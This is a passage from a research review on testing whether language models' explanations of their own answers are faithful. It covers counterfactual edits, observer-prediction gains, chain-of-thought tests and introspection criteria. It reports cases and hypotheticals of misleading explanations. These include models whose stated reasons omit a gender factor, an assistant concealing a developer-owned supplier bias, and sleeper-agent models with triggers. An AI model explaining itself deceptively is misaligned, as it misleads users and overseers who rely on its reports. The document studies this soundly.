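Some of those successes are probably near-copies of each other, since the program searches around each one, and an auditor needs only one pair to show that a hidden factor matters. The approach does prevent the company from tampering with the explanations that guide the search, because the auditor runs LIME herself and the company supplies only decisions.

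Choosing inputs also helps with small regions. If the company states the region and the rule, an auditor can draw n inputs from inside the region and count how often the rule is wrong. Yadav and colleagues use a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, to bound the probability that such an estimate is off by Δ or more:

P(error ≥ Δ) ≤ 2e^(−2Δ²n)

She needs 1,060 inputs to be within five percentage points with 99% confidence, whether the region covers a tenth of the data or a billionth.

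Producing the inputs is then the hard part. If only one real applicant in a billion falls in the region, the auditor has to invent the others, and she needs to know what realistic ones would look like. Yadav and colleagues also argue that when a company is likely to be lying, the auditor does better to ignore the explanations and test random pairs. If 5% of pairs are incoherent, about 90 random pairs (180 inputs) are enough to find one with 99% confidence. That is about a sixth of the inputs needed to check one Anchors rule to within five percentage points.

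Random cases are still useful for estimating how often explanations fail in ordinary use. Camburu and colleagues found contradictions between written explanations by searching for them, and a search for failures can't provide that estimate.

### Applying these tests to language models

The person testing a language model usually writes the inputs, so the bounds for random samples don't limit her in the same way. In the résumé check, she can use the model's explanation to write a résumé with the same career and a computer science degree, instead of waiting for such a candidate to apply. She can then test the model's claim about that candidate with one query, or a few if the model's answers vary.

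Broader explanations are harder to test, even when the tester can choose any input. Suppose a hiring assistant's explanation for rejecting a candidate is a lack of management experience. The explanation doesn't specify whether this reason applies to every job or only to senior ones, so the tester has to make an auxiliary assumption. If she wrongly assumes that it applies to every job, the assistant may accept a junior candidate without management experience and seem to contradict an explanation that was correct.

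Incoherent pairs are easier to adapt, because the tester needs to know only which factors the model's explanation lists. If the assistant says it considered only qualifications and experience, she can test this by changing the candidate's age. The test works whether or not the assistant meant to deceive anyone. But changing one feature of a résumé can change another. If she makes the candidate older by moving the graduation date back, the degree also becomes less recent, and the assistant could fairly count that as part of the qualifications.

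Language models may also answer the same question differently on different runs. If a model accepts a borderline candidate half the time, whatever the candidate's age, two runs with different ages will disagree half the time by chance. Borderline candidates are the most likely to reveal a hidden factor, but the model's answers may also vary most on them. The tester therefore has to compare acceptance rates over many runs. If the true rates are 60% for the younger version of a candidate and 40% for the older one, ten runs of each will show no difference, or a difference in the wrong direction, about a quarter of the time. With 100 runs of each, the chance falls to well under 1%.

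## Language models' explanations of their own answers

Researchers used to produce counterfactual explanations of a classifier's decisions with a separate model. That model had often learned from the explanations of people who knew nothing about how the classifier worked. A chatbot, by contrast, uses the same weights (the numbers it learned in training) to answer and to explain. Madsen and colleagues point out that it could therefore, in principle, simulate its own decisions when it explains them.

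In other respects, self-explanations are harder to test. They can take any wording, so it isn't always clear what behaviour they predict. A chatbot's answer is a word such as "positive", and the company that runs the chatbot often doesn't disclose the probability the model gave that word. The removal scores for attribution algorithms need these probabilities, so a tester can't simply reuse the scores on a chatbot.

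### Asking ChatGPT for scores

One solution is to ask the model itself for numerical scores. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to label 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They also asked it to state its confidence in each label from 0 to 1 and to rate the importance of every word from −1 to 1. They could then remove the words rated most important, ask again and see how far the confidence fell.

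The importance scores were too coarse to rank the words. Sentences averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used an average of only 2.72 different scores per sentence when it explained before answering, and 5.69 when it answered first. Many were round numbers such as 0.5. When the prompt included examples with finer scores, ChatGPT copied some of them. In one example, "great" had a score of 0.825, and ChatGPT then gave "great" the same score in a different review.

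The confidence scores barely changed when words were removed. ChatGPT's confidence was 0.90 for "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" and 0.80 when only "One of the, movies" was left. When it gave its explanation before its answer, removing a single word left its confidence unchanged for 82.6% of words. Huang and colleagues suggest that it could guess the missing words and treated the gaps as typing errors.

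This undermined one of their tests, which correlates each word's importance with the change in confidence when that word is removed. Leave-one-out defines importance as this change, so its correlation should be a perfect 1. Instead it was 0.00 when ChatGPT explained first and −0.02 when it answered first, because so many words had tied scores and the test broke ties at random. Since the test gave such a low score to an explanation that is correct by definition, its scores for other explanations are very weak evidence of whether they are correct.

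ChatGPT's explanations did about as well as LIME's on a test that removes several words. ChatGPT's scored 0.19 for comprehensiveness and LIME's scored 0.17 when ChatGPT explained before answering, and both scored 0.27 when it answered first. LIME needed an average of 183 altered sentences for each explanation, so self-explanations would be a substitute that takes less computation if they were equally good. But the two methods often disagreed about which words mattered, and Huang and colleagues say their tests may have been too weak to tell good explanations from bad ones.

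Asking for an explanation may also change the answer. ChatGPT labelled 92% of the sentences correctly when it gave no explanation, 88% when it answered and then explained, and 85% when it explained first. The gap between 92% and 88% is only four sentences, so it could be due to chance. But the prompt helps determine the answer, and Huang and colleagues treat the same model with a different prompt as a different model. A tester who uses one prompt for the original text and another for the altered text therefore has the same problem as ROAR, which tests a different classifier from the one the explanation describes.

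### Three checks that need only a label

Madsen and colleagues dropped the scores and asked only for a label, which could be "unknown". They check three kinds of explanation.

For a *counterfactual*, the model edits the text to reverse the label, and the explanation passes if the model then gives the opposite answer. For a *word list*, the model lists the words needed to determine the label. The testers black out those words, and the list passes if the model then answers "unknown". For a *redaction*, the model blacks out the words itself, which may be easier because language models are good at copying text. A redaction also passes if the model then answers "unknown".

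The résumé example put the first answer and the edit in one session, but the main experiments ran each step in a separate session, so the model explained its answer without seeing it. The standard prompt asked which words were most important for determining the sentiment of the review, without mentioning the model. Madsen and colleagues also tried asking how "you" would classify the text and how "a human" would. The change made little difference to Llama 2 70B, although a model with some knowledge of itself might do better when the question is about "you".

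This fits a possibility that Madsen and colleagues raise. A model that imitates people well enough, both when it classifies and when it explains, would pass the checks without any self-knowledge.

The models tested were chat versions of Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion weights), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). These 2023 models are long outdated, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table shows where the explanations of the largest model, Llama 2 70B, were reliable.

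| Dataset | Task | Items | Counterfactuals reliable? | Word lists reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Decide whether a film review is positive or negative | 25,000 | Yes | No |
| bAbI-1 | Answer a question about a short artificial story | 1,000 | No | Yes |
| MCTest | Answer a multiple-choice question about a story | 600 | No | No |
| RTE | Decide whether a statement follows from a text | 277 | No | Yes |

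Its redactions did almost exactly as well as its word lists. Among other models, Llama 2 did best on film reviews with counterfactuals, Mistral with word lists and Falcon 40B with redactions. Mistral's word lists for these reviews were far better than those of any other model, including one ten times its size. Larger models usually did better, but Falcon 40B did worse than Falcon 7B at redacting the bAbI-1 stories, where only two words matter, a person and a place.

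Madsen and colleagues conclude that people should not trust self-explanations in general, because their faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. Even if a model's explanations of its answers about film reviews are faithful, its explanations on other tasks may not be.

The evaluation included only the items that a model had classified correctly. For a counterfactual, the model was asked to edit the text so that its label became the opposite of the correct one. If a model had already called a positive review negative, it could return the review unchanged and pass. Discarding misclassified items prevents this, but it also means that each model was tested on a different set of items, so comparisons between models are rough.

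### Failures and easy passes

Madsen and colleagues treat a failure as less informative than a pass because the wording of the request may have caused it. They therefore tried six wordings for each kind of explanation with Llama 2 70B. The results barely changed, so the wording probably didn't cause the model's failures. They don't claim that the model could never explain its answers faithfully, but they consider even one wording that produces unfaithful explanations a serious problem, since the public won't know which wording to use.

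Their examples show that a pass can also be uninformative. One review said that Ned Kelly was an important story to Australians but that the film was awful, with an Irish accent for Ned and a setting that looked like America. Llama 2 70B, asked to make the review positive with as few edits as possible, rewrote nearly all of it as a glowing recommendation. When the request was worded differently, it reversed almost every statement, so that the story became unimportant and the accent Australian. Both versions passed, but replacing only "awful" and "worst" would probably have been enough, and would have shown much more clearly what the model had relied on.

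Word lists can be too long in the same way. The task in one RTE item is to decide whether a news report implies that Hotmail has raised its storage capacity to 250MB. The model's list included "Hotmail" and "250MB", but also Google, Yahoo and Lycos, which appear in the report only as rivals. The model answered "unknown" when all these words were blacked out, so the list passed. The check can't detect the unnecessary names, because adding words to a list that already works only makes the text harder to classify. A stricter check would be to find the shortest list that still leads to "unknown".

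### Edits that flip the answer and edits that stay small

Mayne and colleagues found a way to measure how much larger an edit is than it needs to be. Their datasets contain every combination of a few features, such as 80 ages and 24 levels of education. By asking a model about all 1,920 combinations, they could map its answers completely and look up the smallest change that would flip any one of them. If x is the original input, x′ the model's edit and x\* the closest input with the other answer, then

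excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x\*)

Here d is the distance between two inputs, on a scale where 1 is the greatest distance in the dataset.

When asked only for an edit that would flip its answer, o3 always gave one that worked, but its edits were larger than necessary. Their average excess distance, as a fraction of the dataset's width, was 0.16 on questions about income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. Across all seven models and three datasets, only 2.89% of edits were the smallest possible.

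A large edit passes easily because it works almost wherever the model's answer changes. Suppose a model judges houses only by floor area, in steps of 500 square feet, and says that a house of 1,500 square feet is not worth $1.5 million. Its answer could change at any of 17 sizes from 2,000 to 10,000 square feet. An edit to 10,000 square feet passes in all 17 cases, so a pass rules out none of them, whereas an edit to 3,000 passes in only three, so a pass rules out the other 14.

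When Mayne and colleagues asked models for the smallest edit that would change their answers, o3's success rate fell to about 40%. Its successful edits had a mean excess distance of at most 0.02 on each dataset. But excess distance counts only successful edits, and an edit can't overshoot by more than its own size. A model that always made tiny edits would therefore score very well, even though it would succeed only when the original input was already close to the point where the answer changes. The share of edits that were exactly right is more informative. It rose to an average of 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

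Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this. When o3 was given four houses and asked which was closest to a fifth, it was right in all 1,000 trials. Mayne and colleagues also read 30 samples of the reasoning that another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, wrote before its edits. In these samples, the model compared distances correctly but discussed the classifier as if it were another system, and it never considered what its own answer would be. When the researchers told it to predict its own answers, its success rate rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%, and its successful edits became slightly larger.

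*Mind the Gap*, a 2025 study of models with 1 to 70 billion weights, likewise reports that counterfactual self-explanations don't always flip the answer. Larger models do better on ordinary text. Kalyvas and colleagues asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families for minimal edits to film reviews and pairs of sentences. The share of edits that flipped the answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Going from 1 billion to 70 billion weights takes about six doublings, so the difference is large.

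The larger models' edits also fell more often on words that people had marked as evidence for the correct label. Kalyvas and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. But the larger models might just know more about what makes a review positive, which would improve both their classifications and their edits.

The wording of a prompt can make a model's edits more plausible but less faithful as explanations. When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the key words before changing them, the edits became smaller and agreed better with the human markings, but flipped the answer less often.

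### Letting an observer make the prediction

A model often explains an answer with a general statement instead of an edit. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* gives the example of a model that answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. Someone who read this explanation would expect the model to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" as well. *Counterfactual simulatability* is the degree to which an explanation lets an observer predict the model's answers to related questions.

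Madsen and colleagues note that people found the explanations in that study very convincing, but that how convincing they were did not correlate with how well people could predict the model. They also object that an observer may predict the answer from knowledge of the world, without using the explanation. For example, someone who knows about penguins could predict that the model will say no about them, despite the explanation.

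Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, deal with this objection by having the observer predict twice. The observers are five other language models. Each sees a question, the tested model's answer and a related question, and predicts how the tested model will answer the related question. It then makes another prediction with the explanation as well. If A₀ is the observers' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the *normalized simulatability gain* is

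NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If the explanations raise prediction accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the NSG is 30%. A negative NSG means that the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

The questions came from seven datasets, on subjects including heart disease, income, employees who might quit and moral dilemmas, with 1,000 pairs of questions from each. For most of them, the related question was a real record that differed from the original in at most two features. Choosing similar records avoids testing what the observer knows about the model beyond its explanation. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and gives a comparison of their weights as its reason. To predict its answer about a pea and a dollar bill, the observer would need to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

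Explanations made the observers more accurate for all 18 models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the NSG from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average NSG was 42.8% on diabetes but 6.0% on moral dilemmas. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more helpful explanations, but Mayne, Kang and colleagues found no clear trend with size among closed models.

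This method differs from direct re-testing in who chooses the test and who interprets the explanation. In the résumé check, the model supplies the test input, so it can pick an easy one, as o3 did when it turned small houses into mansions. In the observer method, the researchers choose the related question, and the explanation has to help with whichever one they choose. The observer also works out what the explanation implies, so the method can handle free-text explanations that don't name a test input.

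The result then depends on the observer as well as the explanation. An observer may misread a faithful explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that stronger observers might learn more from the explanations or predict better without them. In terms of the first section's four steps, the test adds another auxiliary assumption, about the observer's skill.

The gain also measures how much the observer learns, which isn't quite the same as faithfulness. Suppose a model rejects loan applicants because of their low incomes and gives this as its reason. If the observer had already assumed this, the explanation adds nothing and its NSG is zero, even though it is faithful. An explanation can also help the observer without giving a reason. An observer who reads "This was a close call" learns that a small change might flip the answer, but not what the model based its answer on.

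### Explanations from other models

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but came from another family. They used the three best models in each family and only observers from outside both families.

| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations | Difference in points |
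|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations did better in every model family, by more than chance would explain. Mayne, Kang and colleagues interpret this as evidence of privileged access. Part of the advantage could come from the private reasoning many of these models write before answering, but the Gemma 3 models don't write any and still had a small advantage.

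In the table, an outsider's explanation also provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, from 88% for GPT-5 to 95% for Gemma 3. Most of what made the explanations useful was therefore not specific to the model that wrote them. The outsiders were explaining their own answers, which happened to match the tested model's, and had not studied its other decisions. An outsider that had seen a few hundred of those decisions might have closed the remaining gap.

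### Explanations that mislead every observer

Explanations can improve observers' predictions on average even when some of them mislead. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly when they have it. The abstract of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls these explanations "egregiously misleading" and puts their share at 5–15%. The share was highest for the smallest models, at 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B and 12.9% for Gemma 3 1B. It was 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

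In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation was that the numbers were equal and it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The two dilemmas differ only in which group is men and which is women, a factor missing from the explanation, so they form an incoherent pair. However, each model answered each dilemma only once, so chance may have played a part.

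Unlike that example, most of the misleading explanations don't suggest that the model is hiding a bias. In the income questions, they were more common when the related question changed the person's education or occupation, but not when it changed sex, race or age. Mayne, Kang and colleagues therefore think the main problem is that it is difficult to describe how the model uses the features most relevant to the task.

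Some apparent unfaithfulness is only random variation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit self-explanations, because a model can give a different answer and a different explanation each time it runs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues estimated how much this matters by running two models many times on the related questions and calculating the score of an imaginary observer who always predicts the model's most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, this observer's NSG would be 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the real observers with explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Random variation therefore limits the score, but the explanations provided less than half of the possible gain.

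## Whether consistency shows that an explanation is faithful

Researchers usually call the insertion test, the reconstruction test and their successors "faithfulness tests". In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank (2024) argue that the name is wrong, because these tests measure only self-consistency. Their argument runs as follows:

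1. A faithful explanation accurately describes the process that led the model to its answer.
2. Existing tests alter the input and compare the model's outputs, without examining that process.
3. Different processes can produce the same outputs.
4. Therefore, a model can pass the tests even if its explanation doesn't describe its process.

Parcalabescu and Frank's extreme case is a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until it meets a trigger. Its explanations could fit its behaviour until someone supplied the trigger. They compare the tester to a police officer who may have to question a suspect for hours before his story becomes inconsistent. They suggest that a test of the model's inner workings would be more like a lie detector.

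The third premise is hard to dispute, and Hoffman made the same point about judges when he noted that two different formulas can give identical ratings. But it shows only that passing a check doesn't prove an explanation is faithful, and passing may still be evidence that it is. A lie detector measures blood pressure and sweat rather than lying, and its value depends on how often liars and honest people produce different readings. The value of a self-consistency check likewise depends on how often unfaithful explanations pass, which has to be found by experiment.

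The second premise is true of the tests that Parcalabescu and Frank discuss, but looking inside the model might not show whether an explanation is faithful either. They worry that a model may use different parameters (weights) to answer and to explain, and they admit that nobody knows how much difference would be too much. But their first premise requires only that an explanation describe the process accurately. An explanation could do that even if different parameters produced it, just as a biographer can correctly describe a decision that a politician made. Whether the process caused the explanation is a separate question, about grounding.

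### Claims about behaviour and claims about process

The best reply to the argument concerns the first premise. "With a computer science degree I would have said yes" is a claim about the model's output, so a tester can check it directly by running the model on the edited résumé. If the output is yes, the claim is true regardless of what happens inside the model, even if the model is a sleeper agent.

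The argument therefore applies to process claims, such as "I compared the degree with the job requirements". It also applies to some extent to broad behavioural claims. "I would reject any biology graduate" covers more résumés than anyone could test, so Parcalabescu and Frank are right that any favourable verdict on it can only be temporary.

It isn't always obvious what an explanation implies about a model's behaviour. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that every test of a feature attribution or rationale checks the model's behaviour against a claim that the tester reads into the explanation. The general definition of faithfulness doesn't specify what that claim should be, so two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin et al. prove that this can happen with ERASER's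 comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores.

Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send to people they turn down, listing the "principal reasons". Suppose an applicant falls 40 points short of approval. Compared with the average applicant, he lost 30 points for large debts and 20 for a short credit history, and the notice gives the debts as the main reason. This is true if it means that the debts lowered his score more than anything else did, but false if it means that he would have got the loan without them, because he would still have been 10 points short.

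Mayne and colleagues avoid the problem of process by defining a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Their observer test measures faithfulness in that sense directly, but people also want an explanation to give the real reason for the behaviour. For example, an office assistant might always recommend the same supplier and say it is the cheapest. The supplier is the cheapest, but the assistant recommends it because the assistant's developer owns it. The explanation predicts every recommendation correctly until the supplier stops being the cheapest. A tester who suspected the real reason could expose it by changing the prices in the prompt, but it is hard to think of every rival explanation worth testing.

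### Whether a faithful explanation has to be consistent

Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency "necessary, but not sufficient" for faithfulness. "Necessary" is too strong, because an accurate explanation can fail a check for several reasons.

The model may misread the test. Suppose it rejected a candidate for lacking a computer science degree and correctly gave that as the reason. The tester changes the degree to "CS", which the model interprets as classical studies, so it rejects the candidate again. The explanation was right, but the model never considered a candidate with a computer science degree.

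Chance can have the same effect. If changing the degree raises the probability of a yes from 20% to 80%, the degree made a large difference, so the model is right to mention it. But the model will still say no in about one out of five new sessions.

The tester may also apply an explanation more widely than it was meant. For example, she may assume that a reason for rejecting a senior candidate applies to junior candidates too.

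Consistency is therefore necessary for faithfulness only when the auxiliary assumptions hold. Parcalabescu and Frank come close to this conclusion when they suggest that edit-based tests give mixed results because the edits vary in quality and nobody verifies that the model has understood them.

### Tests of written reasoning

Most of the explanations discussed so far were written after the answer. A *chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes before it answers, so it may help to produce the answer as well as explain it. Parcalabescu and Frank include two kinds of test for chains of thought.

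Turpin and colleagues introduced the first of these tests in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted a hint in the prompt, such as a statement that the suggested answer is A, or a series of worked examples in which the answer was always A. If the hint changed the model's answer and the reasoning didn't mention it, they counted the reasoning as unfaithful.

Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model can't be expected to mention a hint it hasn't recognised. This answers a charge of dishonesty well, but a charge of unfaithfulness less well. The shoppers who chose the stockings on the right didn't recognise the influence of position, but they were still wrong to deny it. A better defence is that every explanation leaves things out. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought isn't necessarily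 unfaithful just because it doesn't mention the hint. A model might take the hint as a reason to examine option A more closely, and then accurately describe what it found.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also from 2023, Lanham and colleagues altered the model's reasoning instead of the question. They cut it short (*early answering*), inserted a mistake and let the model continue (*adding mistakes*), or replaced it all with dots (*filler tokens*). If the model relies on its reasoning, these changes should often change its answer. They also reworded the beginning of the reasoning and let the model continue (*paraphrasing*), which should not change the answer.

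The first three tests assume that the model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer. In an example from Parcalabescu and Frank, a model works out 3! (1 × 2 × 3), and the tester changes the result in its working from 6 to 8. The model still answers 6, so the test counts the reasoning as unfaithful. But a student who knew the answer, or noticed the misprint, would also write 6. Lanham and colleagues found that the reasoning only slightly improved accuracy, so their model could often have answered from the question alone.

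The same difficulty affects newer versions. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports how often individual reasoning steps were necessary for the answer in 16 recent models. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figure was 74–88% on five of six tasks, while general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus stayed below 18% on film reviews and school maths. The paper calls reasoning with few necessary steps "decorative". But a model that can recognise a negative review without step-by-step reasoning could lose any step without changing its answer, even if every step was accurate.

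### How far the tests disagree

Parcalabescu and Frank ran seven earlier tests on the same 11 models, using 100 items from each of five tasks. For one test, reconstruction, they give results on only one task. The models were versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon, along with GPT-2, which is much older and weaker. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed each test on e-SNLI, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another.

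| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B chat | Mistral 7B chat | Falcon 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 65 | 47 | 60 | 12 | 58 |
| Biasing hints | 1 | 35 | 47 | 1 | 100 |
| Early answering | 53 | 42 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Filler tokens | 57 | 48 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding mistakes | 58 | 38 | 26 | 5 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | 47 | 54 | 59 | 99 | 100 |

Llama 2 7B scores between 1% and 65%, depending on the test. With 100 items, chance could easily move a score by ten points, and results varied considerably when Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the earlier tests on one task, but this variation is far too small to explain the gaps. GPT-2's answer almost never changes, whatever the tester does to the prompt or the reasoning, so it scores 100% on two of the tests of written reasoning and 0% on the other three.

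Something similar happens with the other models. If we add each model's score for early answering to its score for paraphrasing, the total is within ten points of 100 for nine of the 11. Both tests mostly register how readily the answer changes when someone tampers with the reasoning, but they count a change in opposite ways. (The pattern is looser on ComVE, where the totals run from 88 to 131.)

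Parcalabescu and Frank take the disagreement between the tests as support for their view that none of them measures faithfulness. The support is weak, because a test that does measure faithfulness would also disagree with one that doesn't. The insertion test also applies to explanations given after the answer, while the other tests in the table apply to reasoning written before it, so a model could do well on the first and badly on the rest even if every test were accurate. The figures do show that a single test's score can't be taken as a measure of a model's faithfulness in general.

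Conclusions about the effect of model size also depend on the tests used. Parcalabescu and Frank could neither find nor rule out a relation between size and self-consistency. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), which applied insertion tests to 75 models, reports that within each model family, every measure it used improved with size.

### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, asks whether the same parts of the input influenced the answer and the explanation. It uses *Shapley values*, the rule from game theory behind SHAP. The Shapley value of a token is the change it makes to the model's output when it joins the tokens already visible, averaged over every order in which the tokens could be added:

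φⱼ = average of [val(S and j) − val(S)]

Here S is the set of tokens before token j in a given order, and val is the probability of the output when the model receives only those tokens.

Suppose a model labels the three-token review "slow dull film" negative. The probability of "negative" is 50% when all three tokens are hidden, 70% with only "slow" visible, 90% with only "dull" visible and 90% with both. Revealing "film" never changes the probability, so its value is zero and only the order of the other two matters. If "slow" is revealed first, it adds 20 points and "dull" adds another 20. If "dull" is revealed first, it adds 40 and "slow" adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, "slow" adds 10 points and "dull" adds 30, which together account for the rise from 50% to 90%.

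CC-SHAP then divides each value by the sum of the absolute values, which gives the answer a profile of 0.25 for "slow", 0.75 for "dull" and 0 for "film".

The explanation usually has several tokens, so the program calculates a profile for each one and averages them. Suppose the explanation is "It drags". The profile of "It" is 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, because the word refers to the film, and the profile of "drags" is 0.8, 0 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4.

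The last step compares the two profiles by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they have the same proportions, 0 if they have nothing in common and −1 if they are opposites. With a for the answer's profile and e for the explanation's:

CC-SHAP = Σ aⱼeⱼ / (√Σ aⱼ² × √Σ eⱼ²)

For "It drags", this is 0.2/(0.79 × 0.65), or about 0.39. If the model had generated "It's boring", with a profile of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the score would have been 0.99. That seems right, since the answer depended mainly on "dull".

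CC-SHAP measures which tokens influenced the explanation, but not what the explanation claims about them, so a false explanation can get a high score. For example, the explanation "It isn't boring" might have almost the same profile of token influences as "It's boring". Similar profiles also don't show that the same process produced the answer and the explanation. Adding 7 and 8 is a different process from multiplying them, but both results depend on the same two numbers.

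Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP measures self-consistency, but they consider similar profiles necessary for faithfulness. Even this is doubtful. The explanation "I called this film negative because it is dull" would be accurate, but many of its tokens would have little to do with "dull" and would pull its average profile away from the answer's.

They also count it as an advantage that nobody has to edit the input. Nobody has to write the edits, but the program hides tokens to calculate Shapley values, so the model has to process fragments such as "slow film". Removal tests have the same problem with damaged inputs. The number of possible fragments also doubles with every token, so the program samples them at random, and it still takes about four minutes per item.

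CC-SHAP gives much steadier results than the other tests when repeated. Its scores are low, with averages between −0.37 and 0.35 across 11 models, five tasks and both kinds of explanation. The highest average is for GPT-2's reasoning on ComVE, where the model's answers were no better than chance.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) instead compares influences inside the model. It uses *activation patching*, which copies part of the model's internal activity from one run into another to see what that part does, to check whether the same parts matter to the answer and to the explanation. This avoids damaged inputs and brings the test closer to the model's process. But it too compares where the answer and the explanation came from, so a further step would be needed to show that the explanation describes the process correctly.

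### Scoring the tests against known reasons

Experimenters can find out how well a test works by trying it on explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful, as Zaman and Srivastava did with their altered models. In the first version of their paper, from February 2025, some tests did very well with one model and badly with the other.

On a task about analogies, CC-SHAP rated the faithful explanation higher in 90% of cases with Gemma 2 9B when the explanation followed the answer, and in 94% when it came first. With a Qwen model the figures were 35% and 32%, worse than guessing. The alterations also worked least well on this task, judging by whether each altered model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one, so CC-SHAP's best scores come from the least reliable labels. On the other three tasks it scored between 47% and 60%.

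The filler-token test was just as uneven. On fact-checking it scored 82% with Qwen and 28% with Gemma, and it averaged 49% across all tasks and both models. The published version of the paper, from November 2025, still ranks it as the best test overall, but notes that performance varies with the task and the model. This much variation makes the ranking a poor basis for choosing a test.

A clearer lesson is to measure changes in probability, not just whether the answer changed. When Zaman and Srivastava scored the filler-token test on Qwen's fact-checking as pass or fail, the test ranked the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one less than 1% of the time, compared with 82% when they used probabilities. Replacing either explanation with dots usually left the answer unchanged, so the two explanations tied, and ties counted as misses. In the published version, they add that the probability-based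 scores can be sensitive to noise.

These known reasons are somewhat artificial. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava planted the false facts through the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves. In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) used reasoning that models had written on their own. They designed tasks where the output shows which intermediate steps the model must have computed. They could then judge whether a chain of thought was faithful by checking it against those steps.

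Their collection has 3,066 labelled chains from ten models and 13 tasks. They scored each test by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen faithful chain above a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so guessing gives 0.50. Most of the tests scored close to that, and did worse on longer chains. The best test for whole chains reached 0.70, and a different test was best for single steps, at 0.59. Neither worked well for the other's task, and both needed a lot of computation.

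*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) took its labels from human experts, who marked chains of thought as unfaithful from visible signs, on the grounds that the true reasoning can't be observed. This has the problem that Jacovi and Goldberg raised about human judges. A test could agree with the experts by detecting reasoning that looks bad, and so miss reasoning that is false but well written.

A test that scores 0.70 is only slightly better than no test. If its scores for faithful and unfaithful chains follow bell curves of the same width, a cut-off halfway between the two averages passes about 64% of the faithful chains and 36% of the unfaithful ones. If a chain was as likely to be faithful as not before the test, the probability that it is faithful is then about 64% after a pass and 36% after a failure.

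## When a consistent self-report counts as introspection

Suppose a model that helps people choose flats reports that floor area matters most to it. When a tester shows it new pairs of flats, it keeps choosing the larger one. The self-report fits the behaviour, but the model may have no knowledge of itself. Most people want a larger flat, and the model was trained on a great deal of what people write about flats. It could use this common knowledge to choose a flat and, separately, to report what matters in choosing one.

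*Privileged access* is a stricter requirement than consistency. The report must be more accurate than an outsider's guess based on the same behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson applied a similar standard to people when they compared participants' reasons with observers' guesses. Another possible requirement is *grounding*, which means that what a report describes must have caused the report. To test this, an experimenter could alter the model so that it chose flats by natural light. A grounded report would change with the choices, while a report drawn from common knowledge would still name floor area.

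A report can have either property without the other. If the model's preference for large flats causes its report, the report is grounded, but an outsider could still guess it. A developer might also train the model to recite a description of a quirk it has never shown in public. Outsiders would not know about the quirk, but the report would not be grounded, because the model would go on reciting it if the quirk disappeared.

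### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions that a model's description of its internal state must meet:

1. **Accuracy.** The description is correct.
2. **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but perhaps only because its training taught it the phrase.
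3. **Internality.** The influence doesn't pass through the model's own output. A model that rereads its last few sentences, sees that they are all about one subject and reports an obsession has learned this as any reader could.
4. **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers the state as its own before putting it into words.
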